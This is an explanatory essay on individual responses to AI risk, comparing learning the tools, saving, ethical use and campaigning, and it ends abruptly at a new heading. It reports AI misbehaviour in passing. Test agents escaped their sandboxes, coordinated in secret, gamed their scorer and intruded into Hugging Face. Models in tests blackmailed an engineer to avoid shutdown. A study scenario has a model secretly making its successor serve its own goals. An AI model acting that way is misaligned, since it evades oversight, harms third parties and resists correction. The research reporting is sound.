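# What one person can do about advanced AI: learning the tools, raising awareness, and the part institutions play

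## Kinds of AI risk and what a person can do about each

Artificial intelligence (AI) covers computer systems that write text, answer questions, recognise images and produce software. The newest also carry out long tasks on a computer without a person directing each step, and developers call these systems agents. A few companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models and are known as frontier developers. Almost everyone else encounters AI as a user, as an employee of a firm that has bought it, or as someone affected by a decision made with its help.

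Worries about AI range from losing a job to human extinction. Commentators tell people to master the tools, save money, use AI ethically or not at all, talk to their neighbours and write to their legislators, or leave their jobs to work on AI risk. Each piece of advice applies to some of these dangers but not to others, so this section describes the dangers first.

### Four kinds of risk, by who can prevent them

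*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) is one attempt to map the whole field. In late 2025, 272 international experts rated 24 risks in a Delphi study, answering the same questions over three rounds and seeing a summary of the other answers between rounds. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks if companies and governments carry on as they do now. Catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. These are judgements by people who work on AI risk, and there is no series of past catastrophes to check them against.

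The panel also rated users and the general public as the most vulnerable to harm, and developers of general-purpose models and the bodies that write and enforce rules as the most responsible for addressing the risks. This result follows partly from the definitions, because the researchers counted capability and causal influence as components of responsibility, and a company that builds a model is unlikely to score low on either. The ratings are still a fair picture of who can act, which varies a good deal from one risk to another.

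A worker can partly protect herself against losing her job or pay to AI. She can learn the new tools, move towards work that machines do badly, or save money. But her employer decides how many people to keep, and governments set the rules on dismissal and benefits. *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026) repeats a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. This is a forecast from the head of a company that sells the technology.

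A person has the most direct control over the risks of fraud, error and dependence in daily use. They may act on a false answer, pay a scammer who has cloned a relative's voice, or rely on a chatbot companion instead of other people. *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado, 2025) cites research in which AI assistants misrepresented news content 45% of the time, and readers who know this can check what an assistant tells them. But AI companies decide how confident an answer sounds and whether a teenager can open a companion app.

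Another risk is that other people will misuse AI for cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, or large-scale propaganda. This can harm people who have never used an AI system. Developers can prevent some of this misuse by limiting what their models will do and who can use them. The police can also prevent some of it, as can the operators of hospitals, banks and power grids by patching their software. An individual can secure her own accounts, which makes her a harder target but doesn't stop the attacker from trying someone else.

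Loss of control means AI systems acting against their operators' intentions in ways that people cannot stop or reverse. In a September 2026 essay quoted by the news site Common Dreams, Amodei listed it first among AI's dangers, before misuse and economic disruption. The developer that trains and tests a system has the most direct influence over this risk, and governments can set conditions on the developer. A member of the public can affect it only through developers and governments.

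These categories are rough. Voice-cloning fraud involves misuse by someone else, but it also depends on the victim's vigilance. Several of the panel's 24 risks, such as discrimination by automated decisions or the concentration of power in a few firms, don't clearly fit any category. With those risks, too, the person harmed could seldom have prevented the harm.

### Personal protection and harm reduction

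Personal protection is easy to confuse with harm reduction. A response to AI risk gives personal protection if it makes harm less likely or less severe for the person who acts, and it brings harm reduction if it lowers the total harm from AI, whoever would have suffered it.

An analyst in an office of ten might learn to do in an hour, with an AI tool, what used to take her a day. If her employer then decides that eight analysts are enough, her skill may well keep her among the eight, but two people still lose their jobs. If her speed instead won the firm enough business to keep all ten, she would have reduced the harm as well as protected herself. Whether learning the tools prevents job losses or only changes who loses a job therefore depends on what employers do with the time that AI saves.

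No skill of that sort bears on what happened in July 2026 to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards and ran the models inside sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have had no open route to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents stuck on their tasks, some of which may have had no solution, looked for ways to cheat. From 8 July they left one another messages on a shared server for software packages and reached the internet by exploiting a flaw in it. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and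 collaboration* (2026), counts roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. It found that about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly, it seemed, to work out how the automated scorer judged their answers. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed in a public dataset. Over the next three days, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents combined these with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, ran code on its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on 19 July, and the company disclosed its own part two days later. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data and called the episode a "warning shot".

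If a few Hugging Face users had handled credentials more carefully, they would have closed one route for the intrusion, but skill with a chatbot would not have closed any. The people best placed to prevent the intrusion worked at OpenAI, where a team had noticed message-board activity in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that the test could go on. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) makes the same point more bluntly. The exact counts deserve some caution, because METR's investigators gave much of the reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. The OpenAI and METR accounts are also not fully independent, because OpenAI supplied METR's data and used METR's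 findings in its own report.

### The responses on offer

Common advice comes down to six things a person can do. Some address a risk directly, while others work only through a law or a company's decision.

| Response | Risks it could touch | Who gains if it works |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the tools | Job and pay loss; fraud and error in daily use | Mostly the learner |
| Saving and household preparation | Job and pay loss; disruption after a cyberattack or an epidemic | The household |
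| Ethical use or refusal | Error and dependence; developers' conduct, if enough customers join in | People the user deals with; others only if many take part |
| Talking and campaigning | All four, by way of laws and company policy | Everybody |
| Voting and contacting representatives | All four, by way of laws | Everybody whom the law covers |
| Changing career | Chiefly misuse and loss of control | Everybody |

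Shumer, who runs an AI company, advises readers to pay $20 a month for a leading model, use it for real work, and spend an hour a day trying something new with it. He also tells them to build up savings and be wary of debt that assumes their present income. He says the advantage of learning the tools early disappears once everyone has caught on, so doing it protects almost only the person who does it.

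Household preparation, such as storing food and water or keeping copies of important documents, helps in emergencies short of the worst cases. A family with a week's supplies will get through a cyberattack on the power grid more comfortably than a family without them, but the supplies are no use if people permanently lose control of AI systems that are hostile to them.

Ethical use includes checking an AI's output before passing it on, being open about having used AI, and declining to make fake images of real people. Some people go further and refuse to use AI products at all, often because of the energy they use. Maitra and colleagues value such restraint when people choose it, but object to anyone expecting it of them.

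In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives careers advice to people who want to do good through their work, suggests ways to change what companies and governments do. These include speaking candidly to friends and colleagues, posting one's views repeatedly on social media, and writing to, calling or visiting elected representatives in one's own words. 80,000 Hours grants that each person has a modest effect but argues that the public as a whole could have an enormous one.

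A vote is a less precise message than a letter because it covers every issue at once. An issue's influence on an election depends on its salience, which is how high it ranks among the things that decide a person's vote. In 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin judged that AI fell outside the top three issues in the American midterm elections of November 2026 and was perhaps the fourth or fifth driver of the backlash among voters. This is one commentator's estimate, and he wants the issue to rank higher.

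Changing career is the most demanding option and the one open to the fewest people. The paths in 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* include technical safety research, government policy, computer security and AI hardware. Somebody who takes one of them joins the developers, regulators or researchers who can act directly on misuse and loss of control. Luisa Rodriguez used to hedge when people asked her whether they should make the switch. By the end of November 2026, in 80,000 Hours' *It's still up to us in 2027*, she was urging everyone able to help to do so.

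### The collective action problem

Much of the doubt about campaigning and voting comes from the collective action problem, in which everyone gains if enough people act, but each person gains little by acting alone.

Suppose a town of 10,000 people faces some harm from AI, and each resident can spend an evening writing to the authorities about it. In this invented example, the evening is worth $50 to the resident, and each letter lowers the expected harm to the town by $500, or five cents per person. A resident who writes alone gives up $50 worth of time and gains five cents. If all 10,000 write, the expected harm falls by $5 million, or $500 per person, and everyone is $450 better off. But a resident who doesn't write while the other 9,999 do gains $499.95 and gives up nothing. Whatever the others do, each resident is $49.95 better off not writing. If everyone reasons this way, nobody writes,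 even though each writer would come out ahead if more than 1,000 took part.

Only people who count just their own gain fall into this trap. Someone who cares about the whole town sees $500 of benefit for $50 of effort, so she has reason to write even if no one else does. The example also assumes that every letter does a little good, but a bill passes or fails as a whole, and people disagree about how much effect one person has.

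Frontier developers face a related problem. MIT's researchers point out that safety benefits everyone, while a developer that slows down alone to invest in it puts itself at a competitive disadvantage. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* explains that each week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. In 2025, OpenAI changed its safety framework so that it could relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. A developer can resist this pressure at least temporarily, as OpenAI did when it paused its biggest training run for some weeks in the summer of 2026. Unlike a resident of the imaginary town, a developer can make a large difference by itself, but the fear of losing ground holds it back. A rule that binds every developer at once would remove the disadvantage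 of going first, which is why much of the argument about AI concerns legal powers over these companies.

### Four positions

Advice to individuals tends to start from one of four positions, though plenty of people hold more than one.

- Learn the tools: Shumer and others hold that disruption is coming whatever any one person does, and that those who become skilled early will fare best.
- Set an ethical example: on this view users should handle AI honestly and carefully, or decline to use it, because what ordinary people accept shapes what others do and what companies sell.
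- Raise awareness: 80,000 Hours argues that most people already want AI developed more carefully and that the missing ingredient is urgency, which talking, posting and lobbying can supply.
- Put the burden on institutions: Maitra and colleagues argue that companies and governments must answer for AI's harms, and that a focus on users' behaviour draws attention away from them.

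## The case for learning to use AI tools

Matt Shumer published his essay "Something Big Is Happening" on the social network X in February 2026, and *Fortune* then ran a shortened version. *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*, a critical review from two days later, reports over 20 million views in the first 24 hours and 65 million by the time of writing. Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening* gives a later figure of more than 80 million. View counts on X don't show how many people read the essay or took its advice.

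Shumer compares AI today to Covid in February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and anyone stockpiling toilet paper looked eccentric. Daily life changed within three weeks, and he thinks AI will bring a much bigger change. His main evidence is his own job. He describes an app in plain English, leaves his computer for four hours, and returns to a finished product that the AI has already tested by clicking through it. He expects lawyers, accountants, doctors and designers to have the same experience within about five years. He thinks people who found ChatGPT unimpressive in 2023 were right at the time, but are still judging AI by a product that has since been replaced.

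Shumer therefore tells readers to select the most capable model in the settings instead of the faster default, and to give it the work that takes most of their time, such as an entire contract or a client's full tax return. He promises that anyone who experiments for an hour a day for six months will understand what is coming better than 99% of the people around them, though the 99% figure is rhetorical.

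The essay argues that skill with AI keeps a person employable, that using AI shows what it can do, and that a person loses little by practicing if the forecast is wrong. These claims deserve separate treatment because they depend on different assumptions, and one could be false even if the others are true.

### Staying employable

Shumer says that someone who tells a meeting she used AI to do three days' analysis in an hour will be the most valuable person in the room. But he also thinks AI leaves displaced workers nowhere to go. Factory workers displaced by earlier machines could retrain for office jobs, whereas AI is getting better at whatever a person might retrain for. If he is right about that, learning the tools early gives workers more time but little else.

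Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, is more hopeful about the medium term. In the organization's *How not to lose your job to AI*, he argues that automation lowers the value of the skill a machine takes over but often raises the value of the skills the machine lacks, because these become the bottleneck. He gives the example of cash machines. After banks began installing them, tellers per branch fell from 21 to 13. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened many more, and total teller employment rose for two decades. Tellers shifted from counting money to talking to customers. Their numbers peaked in 2008 and have since fallen, probably because of online banking.

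With 13 tellers per branch instead of 21, banks had to increase the number of branches by more than 62% before total teller employment could rise. Todd's argument requires a similar surge in demand wherever AI makes workers more productive. That is plausible for software or healthcare, where people would buy far more at a lower price, but much less plausible for tax returns, since most people need only one a year.

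Todd's main practical advice is to learn to use AI to solve real problems. Besides writing good prompts, this includes choosing the right problem, writing a clear specification, building in checks for errors and taking responsibility for the result. He also expects management, social skills and complex physical work to become more valuable. But he told Qureshi (2026), who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, that a student who could go into consulting shouldn't become a plumber instead. White-collar pay is so much higher to begin with, he argued, that plumbers' pay may take a long time to catch up, and the student would do better in an office job that involves a lot of judgement or contact with people.

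All of this assumes that automation stays partial. In the full 80,000 Hours interview, Todd describes an economic model from the research group Epoch AI. If AI eventually does every economically important task, wages in the model rise about tenfold and then crash. If people remain necessary for just 1% of tasks, wages keep rising, and everyone ends up working on that 1%. Todd says he doesn't know which outcome is more likely. The case for employability also assumes that the worker keeps some of the gain from her higher output and that rivals for her job don't learn just as fast. Even if both hold, learning the tools protects only her, and other people benefit only if her employer expands, as in the case of the ten analysts.

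### Finding out what AI can do

Ethan Mollick, who teaches management at the Wharton School and co-directs its Generative AI Labs, gives a reason to use AI that doesn't depend on the job market. In the WBUR radio interview *Are we thinking about AI the wrong way?*, he says that "the only way to know what it's good or bad for" is to use it. He recommends trying it on one's own work or a serious hobby, because people know enough about those to judge the answers. AI is unexpectedly good at some tasks and unexpectedly bad at others, a pattern he calls the jagged frontier, and no manual lists which are which.

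His interviewer, Meghna Chakrabarti, tried this on air by asking ChatGPT what to ask Mollick. It suggested a question about the drivers of successful innovation. Mollick found the suggestions bland. He pointed out that she hadn't told it the programme was about AI or asked it to look up his recent work, and he advised her to push back as she would with an intern. Someone who had only read about chatbots might have taken that first answer as the best ChatGPT could do.

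Mollick writes his own first draft, because writing is a way of thinking for him, and only then asks AI for criticism or for thirty versions of a weak sentence. He warns that people who hand over all their thinking to AI get no benefit from it.

Mollick wants critics of AI to use it as well. He accepts that people have legitimate worries about jobs, the data behind the models and the companies, but he fears that those who would make good critics will stay away. This part of the case for learning the tools has the strongest argument that it reduces harm, since citizens who know what these systems do can argue about them more usefully. Mollick adds that people who start using AI end up liking it, and cites a study by Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation which found that it saved teachers six hours a week. But people who come to like AI may also become less inclined to criticise it.

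His case assumes that experience teaches the right lesson. *What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously* (2026), a guide for general readers, cites a METR trial in which experienced programmers took longer with AI tools while believing they were working faster. So a person can use AI seriously and still be wrong about whether it helps. Timing a few similar tasks with and without it would be an easy way to check. Everyday use also gives little insight into some of the larger dangers, since months of practice with ChatGPT would not have led anyone to expect, for example, the Hugging Face attack.

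### Practice as a cheap bet

The same guide recommends acting early because preparation that proves unnecessary still makes a person better at her job, whereas someone who ignores a correct warning may lose a great deal. It adds that this reasoning "can justify almost anything", so it recommends only steps that would be worth taking even if nothing transformative happens for fifteen years. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How to Draft a Low-Cost AGI-Proof Plan* similarly argues that a quick plan may bring a large gain for little effort, but that changing one's whole life in response to an uncertain prediction is a terrible idea.

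Shumer's programme costs far less for people who can practise at work, as Mollick recommends. An hour a day for six months comes to about 182 hours, more than four full working weeks, plus $120 in subscriptions. In an invented example, a worker values her free time at $20 an hour, and losing her job would cost her $40,000. Practising in her free time then costs her $3,760. To pay for itself through job security alone, it has to cut her chance of losing the job by 9.4 percentage points, which is a lot to expect from spare-time practice. If she practises on work she has to do anyway, and it takes her no longer than before, she pays only the $120, and a cut of 0.3 points is enough. People whose employers forbid AI tools, or whose jobs involve no computer, face the higher cost.

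These sums leave out another possible drawback. The guide warns that a junior analyst who lets AI draft all her memos never learns to structure an argument. She would become worse at her profession despite practising every day. The guide therefore suggests giving AI the routine work and keeping the ambiguous, frustrating tasks that build expertise, even though people most want to hand these over.

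### Money, household and health

Many people who recommend practicing with AI tools also recommend wider preparation. Todd's *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?* (2024) is for people who take seriously the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people can. He suggests getting to know well-informed people who can help with decisions as events unfold, and saving money in case wages collapse. He also suggests gaining citizenship of a country likely to control the wealth AGI creates, such as the United States or a close ally, finding a safe place outside the cities, and having a supportive community. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *How to Prepare for AGI (with Benjamin Todd)* (2025), he covers much of the same ground and adds advice to choose sources of information carefully.

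These steps are meant to be worthwhile even if AGI is a long way away. Savings and friends clearly would be, but emigrating or moving to the countryside would be worthwhile only for people who would have been glad to do so anyway.

Advisers disagree most about money. Todd thinks that long-term debt at a fixed interest rate could be an advantage in an AI boom, when a borrower's income and investments might grow while the repayments stay the same. Shumer is wary of new debt. They are considering different outcomes, but a borrower could face both if she loses her job during a boom. A fixed-rate mortgage makes sense for somebody with enough savings to keep paying it through a long period without work. Somebody without such savings would be safer following Shumer's advice.

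Levin's first piece of advice in *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* (2026) is to spend money now, for example on a family trip to Italy. If AGI goes well, people will be so much richer that the money saved will hardly matter, and if it goes badly, they may be dead. He concludes that people in their thirties or younger will usually do better to spend a dollar today than to keep it until after 2050. One commenter replied that people should accumulate capital before their labour loses its value, especially outside the United States, where governments have no large AI companies to tax. The discussion also included support for an emergency fund. Levin's advice is about money for the distant future, so it doesn't conflict with keeping several months' expenses in the bank.

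He advises households to copy irreplaceable photographs and documents to drives that aren't connected to the internet, in case a cyberattack destroys what they keep online. This is inexpensive and also protects the files if a laptop breaks.

*How I'm preparing for AGI and ASI* (2024) says there isn't much anyone can do to get ready except wait. The first item on Levin's list is to stay alive, which for him means going to the gym, eating well, and avoiding alcohol and tobacco. He adds that accidents, suicide and homicide make up about 58% of the risk of death for Americans aged 15 to 44. If AGI brings much longer lives, he argues, a rider who dies in a motorcycle crash at 35 would lose far more than the 45 years they might now expect to have left. Exercise and careful driving are good advice without any of this reasoning. His advice not to rush into having children is far riskier. It relies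 on fertility medicine being much better in the 2030s, and nobody can undo the delay if the medicine doesn't arrive in time.

### Where personal choices matter most

Some people expect AI to transform the world within a few years but still save for retirement as their parents did. One defence of this comes from the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. If AI becomes extremely capable, things will probably go either very well or very badly. Everyone will be rich or everyone will be dead, and how a particular person trained or invested won't matter much in either case. Personal choices make the most difference if AI is only moderately important, perhaps on the scale of the internet. On this view, a person should plan her private life around that outcome, even if she thinks another one is more likely.

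The table tests this by comparing three kinds of preparation across six outcomes. Its entries are rough judgements of how much each kind would help.

| Outcome | Skill with AI tools | Savings | Emergency supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress stalls | A little | As much as ever | In storms and power cuts |
| AI matters about as much as the internet | A lot, in many jobs | A lot, between jobs | In storms and power cuts |
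| A severe but survivable cyberattack or epidemic | Hardly at all | Some | A lot, for a few weeks |
| AI does nearly all work, and everyone shares the wealth | Hardly at all | Hardly at all | Hardly at all |
| AI does nearly all work, and its owners keep the wealth | Only until wages collapse | Possibly a great deal | Hardly at all |
| Everyone dies | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all |

The argument works well for skill with AI tools, which helps most in the second row, but it is weaker for supplies and savings. Supplies matter most in a disaster that is severe but survivable. Savings could matter enormously if AI replaces most workers and its owners keep the proceeds, and Todd thinks wealth probably will become more concentrated. "Rich or dead" leaves out people who survive but are poor. It is unclear how far an ordinary household could avoid that outcome by saving, and the discussion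 under Levin's post includes doubts that most readers have time to accumulate enough to live on.

The argument also leaves out what a person gives up to prepare, whatever happens. Levin starts from much the same premise, that AGI will go very well or very badly, and concludes that he should take the trip to Italy. Suppose $1,000 spent on a holiday now brings one unit of enjoyment. Invested until 2050, it would bring three units if AI turns out moderately important and none otherwise. Saving is then better only if the moderate outcome is more than one-third likely. Levin puts the chance of AGI before 2037 above 80%. If AGI always led to one extreme or the other, the moderate outcome would have a chance below 20%, and the invested money would be worth less than 0.6 units, so he should take the holiday. Someone who gives the moderate outcome a 50% chance would expect 1.5 units and should save.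 Both can accept that personal choices matter most in the moderate case and still disagree about how much to give up for it.

This reasoning applies only to protecting oneself. Even if savings and skill don't help a person in the extreme cases, efforts to make the good extreme more likely than the bad one may still matter a great deal.

### Objections

Shumer's company, OthersideAI, sells an AI writing assistant called HyperWrite, and his essay invites readers to follow him for advice on the best models. Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, observes that the value of Shumer's company rises when people feel that AI is urgent, though he adds that this doesn't make Shumer wrong. He is more troubled by Shumer's evidence, because a founder with six years in AI is about the least typical user there is. Most workplaces have old computer systems, legal requirements and union contracts,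 and the essay mentions none of these. Kumar, in *Something Big Is Being Sold*, went through the essay claim by claim and found almost nothing false. He objects that it presents true facts without context, so it reads like a pitch.

This is a good reason to discount Shumer's forecast, but a weaker reason to discount his advice, which readers can test on their own work for $20. The advice also comes from people who don't sell AI. Mollick is an academic, though he has written a book about working with AI. Todd has a book to sell too, but his organisation urges people to work on AI's dangers. Pavón himself ends by telling people to pay the $20 and experiment.

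People more enthusiastic about AI than Shumer have also criticized him. Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier (2026), both at the Abundance Institute, object in *Fortune* that comparing AI to a pandemic frightens people and pushes legislators to restrict a technology that anyone with a smartphone can use. They agree with Shumer that individuals should adapt, but they want governments to make that easier through a tax credit for firms that train staff in AI and laws protecting people's right to use it.

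The skills themselves may not last. Shumer expects today's models to be obsolete within a year and tells people to get used to being beginners repeatedly. Mollick says that prompting is becoming easier because newer models understand better what a user wants, and he reduces his advice to being specific and pushing back. If the tools keep getting easier, a latecomer can catch up quickly, and the early start that Shumer values is worth less. Judgement about when to trust AI probably outlasts any particular technique, but it also needs renewing. In 2025 Todd wrote that AI could manage software tasks of only about an hour, and by May 2026 he was calling it very good at tasks of several hours. Someone who formed an opinion in 2025 and then stopped looking would have been badly out of date a year later. To keep that judgement current, returning to the tools every few months matters more than mastering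 them once.

The hardest objection for Shumer to answer is Pavón's, that an hour a day is "laughably inadequate" if the world is on the edge of such an upheaval. Shumer can reply that he promises only a head start, and that even the licensed or hands-on jobs he recommends just delay the effects of AI. That reply is a fair defence of the daily hour, which is still worthwhile if AI turns out to be moderately important. But by giving it, he would concede that private practice would be inadequate for the future he describes.

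In a May 2026 interview, Todd told 80,000 Hours that people could help without changing jobs by donating to organisations working on AI risk, helping others understand what is happening, and building political support for a pause in AI development.

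## The case for setting an ethical example as a user

Shumer advises people on how to benefit from AI, while Mo Gawdat worries about how they influence it. Gawdat was chief business officer of Google X, Google's laboratory for speculative projects, until 2018. In his book *Scary Smart* (2021), he argues that AI systems pick up their values from the way people behave, so anyone who behaves better is helping to make AI safer. If he is right, even people who never use a chatbot can help reduce harm from AI through ordinary decency.

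A good example might also influence other people, who copy it, or companies that want to keep their customers. Neither effect depends on how AI learns, so ethical use could be worthwhile even if Gawdat is wrong about that.

### Gawdat's argument

Gawdat told the NZ Herald about a group of robot arms learning to pick things up. One day an arm lifted a yellow ball and held it up to the camera. The next day all the arms could do it, and two days after that they could pick up anything. He decided he was looking at children who learned extremely fast, and he was alarmed by what they would see when they observed people.

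According to Shortform, a service that summarises books, Gawdat argues that nobody can stop the development of AI because companies and governments are competing for enormous gains. Programmers can't fully control it either, since modern AI systems learn from data instead of following written instructions. That data includes what people write, post, "like" and do, so AI will form its sense of right and wrong from human conduct. Gawdat thinks it is currently learning narcissism, consumerism and conflict. He argues that telling it to be kinder won't work, so people have to be kinder themselves, as parents are when a child is watching.

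"The real teachers of AI are not the developers," he said in an interview with the investment firm Walter Scott. He compared AI to the infant Superman, whose powers are harmless in themselves and who turns out well because his adoptive parents teach him to protect and serve. In a webcast for the property-finance company Walker & Dunlop, he said people should treat one another as good parents treat their children. His practical advice in the book is more modest. He suggests spending less time on social media, ignoring adverts and suggested posts, not sharing fake images, and objecting publicly to AI that spies on people or discriminates against them.

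He has since become gloomier. In an August 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he said he used to think people could still change course, but now expects 12 to 15 years of dystopia, with a clear decline from 2027. He blames human values for this, not the technology, and thinks that handing control to AI will eventually be humanity's salvation, which is almost the opposite of what people who fear loss of control believe. He still told listeners to treat others as they would like to be treated, but he no longer relied on example alone. He also wanted them to press governments to punish harmful uses of AI and to require labels on anything AI generates.

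The robot arms are weak evidence for all this. They improved at grasping by practising it, not by watching how people treat each other, and they didn't learn any values. The story illustrates well how quickly a skill can spread from one machine to the rest.

### How a user's behaviour reaches a model

The first stage of building a chatbot is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists public web pages, forums and blogs among the sources, so anyone who has posted in an open forum may have contributed. This is the stage that most resembles Gawdat's picture. But a model in pretraining receives only what people wrote down and published, so it can learn from a furious post about a difficult neighbour but not from patience that nobody wrote about.

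OpenAI also filters out hate speech, adult content, spam and sites that collect personal details, and adds material that it obtains from partners or generates with its own models. One person's share of the resulting data is tiny. Suppose someone posts a million words over a lifetime, or roughly 1.3 million tokens, the word fragments that models process. In a training set of 500 billion tokens, which is small by commercial standards, that is about one part in 385,000.

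After pretraining, developers train the model on people's ratings of its answers, so that it gives more answers like those rated highly. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* describes trained reviewers who assess whether a reply was poor, inaccurate or harmful and then suggest a better one. Ordinary users can take part by pressing thumbs up or thumbs down, but the company decides what to do with those votes. Voting is also different from setting a good example, because a user who treats her family well still encourages flattery if she rewards it from a chatbot.

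Some developers also train their models on written principles, such as Anthropic's constitution, which ordinary users don't write. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports tests in which a model could blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on documents about the constitution and invented stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another experiment, training on examples of the AI resisting temptation reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, but the rate fell to 3% when researchers rewrote the same answers to include the model's ethical reasoning. Explanation therefore added a great deal to example in these tests, although Gawdat says people must teach AI by what they do and not by what they say. Anthropic was testing its own models, and it concedes that nobody has yet solved the problem of getting highly intelligent ones to act as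 people intend.

Finally, companies train on customers' conversations, which is the most direct way for someone's everyday use of AI to affect a model. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers the privacy policies of six large American developers as of May 2025. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and four appeared to include children's chats. The table gives the main consumer rules from OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) and Google's notice, updated in October 2026.

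| Company | When it trains on chats | How to keep chats out | Worth knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | By default on Free, Plus and Pro plans | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone", or use a temporary chat | Rating a reply can release the whole conversation, even after opting out |
| Anthropic | When the user's training setting is on | Turn the setting off; deleting a chat keeps it out of future training | It keeps chats for five years with the setting on and 30 days with it off |
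| Google | When "Keep activity" is on | Turn it off, or use a temporary chat | With the setting off, sending feedback can still release the last 24 hours of chats |

Business customers get more protection. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company doesn't train on their data unless they opt in.

Even specialists find it hard to establish what these policies are. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, reports that before its policy change in August 2025, Anthropic trained on chats only if users had opted in. That is hard to reconcile with the finding by King and colleagues that all six companies trained on chats by default in May. They also found that policies often omit essential information, so an outsider can't tell whether considerate users make a model more considerate. Gawdat's advice also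 conflicts with ordinary caution about privacy. If the most conscientious users are the most likely to opt out, the companies will train mostly on other people's chats.

### Experiments with the training text

Researchers can test part of Gawdat's claim by changing a model's training data and observing how it behaves. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of a small language model that differed only in the material about AI in their training data. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers removed most discussion of AI with a blocklist that flagged about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus a small share, about 1%, of invented documents such as news articles, research papers and science fiction, in which AIs behaved badly for one version and well for the other. Other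 AI models wrote these documents, nearly 15 million in all.

The researchers then gave each version 4,174 short scenarios, each with a good and a bad option. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' stated goals or, secretly, to the model's own goals. The invented documents dealt with situations like those in only some of the scenarios, so the researchers could check whether any effect carried over to new topics.

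| What the model read | Bad choices, topics in the invented documents | Bad choices, other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text without discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Some of the differences disappeared after the further training that turns a model into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the version trained on text about good AIs still made bad choices only 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the version trained on ordinary text. But the version trained on text about bad AIs now did better than the ordinary one. Bad examples had a lasting effect only in some versions where Tice and colleagues added them late.

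This gives Gawdat's view some support. Existing web text about AI raised the rate of bad choices by 14 percentage points on the first set of questions, though nobody intended it to. Anthropic suspects a similar effect in its own models. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes the company attributing the blackmail mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) likewise treats such findings as evidence that AIs learn characters from pretraining text.

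However, all of this concerns text about AI. Tice and colleagues didn't vary how kindly people wrote to one another, and Gawdat's argument depends on that mattering too. They also improved the score by 36 points with documents that made up about 1% of the text, and they got most of the benefit by adding such documents only in the last tenth of training. The few people who choose those documents have far more influence than the millions who wrote the rest. These results come from a small model answering two-option questions, with one training run per version, so the percentages may not carry over to commercial systems.

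A later experiment on larger models suggests that the last training examples a developer chooses can matter even more. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a game in which a model decides which ship to send on a trading run. They first trained the model on many documents about dispatchers who put a charter of rules before profit. Then they gave it 8,192 practice examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers changed 164 of the practice examples to favour profit and repeated the experiment, the figure fell to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter when asked about it in conversation.

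Baines and colleagues also tested rules that the model had read about but never practised. Their largest model followed these rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a version that hadn't read about them. Reading helped, but it was a poor substitute for practice. They caution that the leading companies may use better methods.

Gawdat's comparison with a child fails here because developers can go through everything a model has seen, delete a tenth of it and insert stories they like better, which parents can't do with a child. He is right that what people write matters in bulk, and that nobody can specify a model's conduct line by line. But the experiments contradict his claim that developers aren't the real teachers. A person who wants AI to have better values would do more by influencing a developer than by being polite online, though there are other good reasons to be polite.

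His advice about clicking is sounder, though it mostly protects the person who follows it. A social media feed that ranks posts by clicks responds directly to each user, so someone who stops clicking on outrage will probably see less of it.

### Honesty between people

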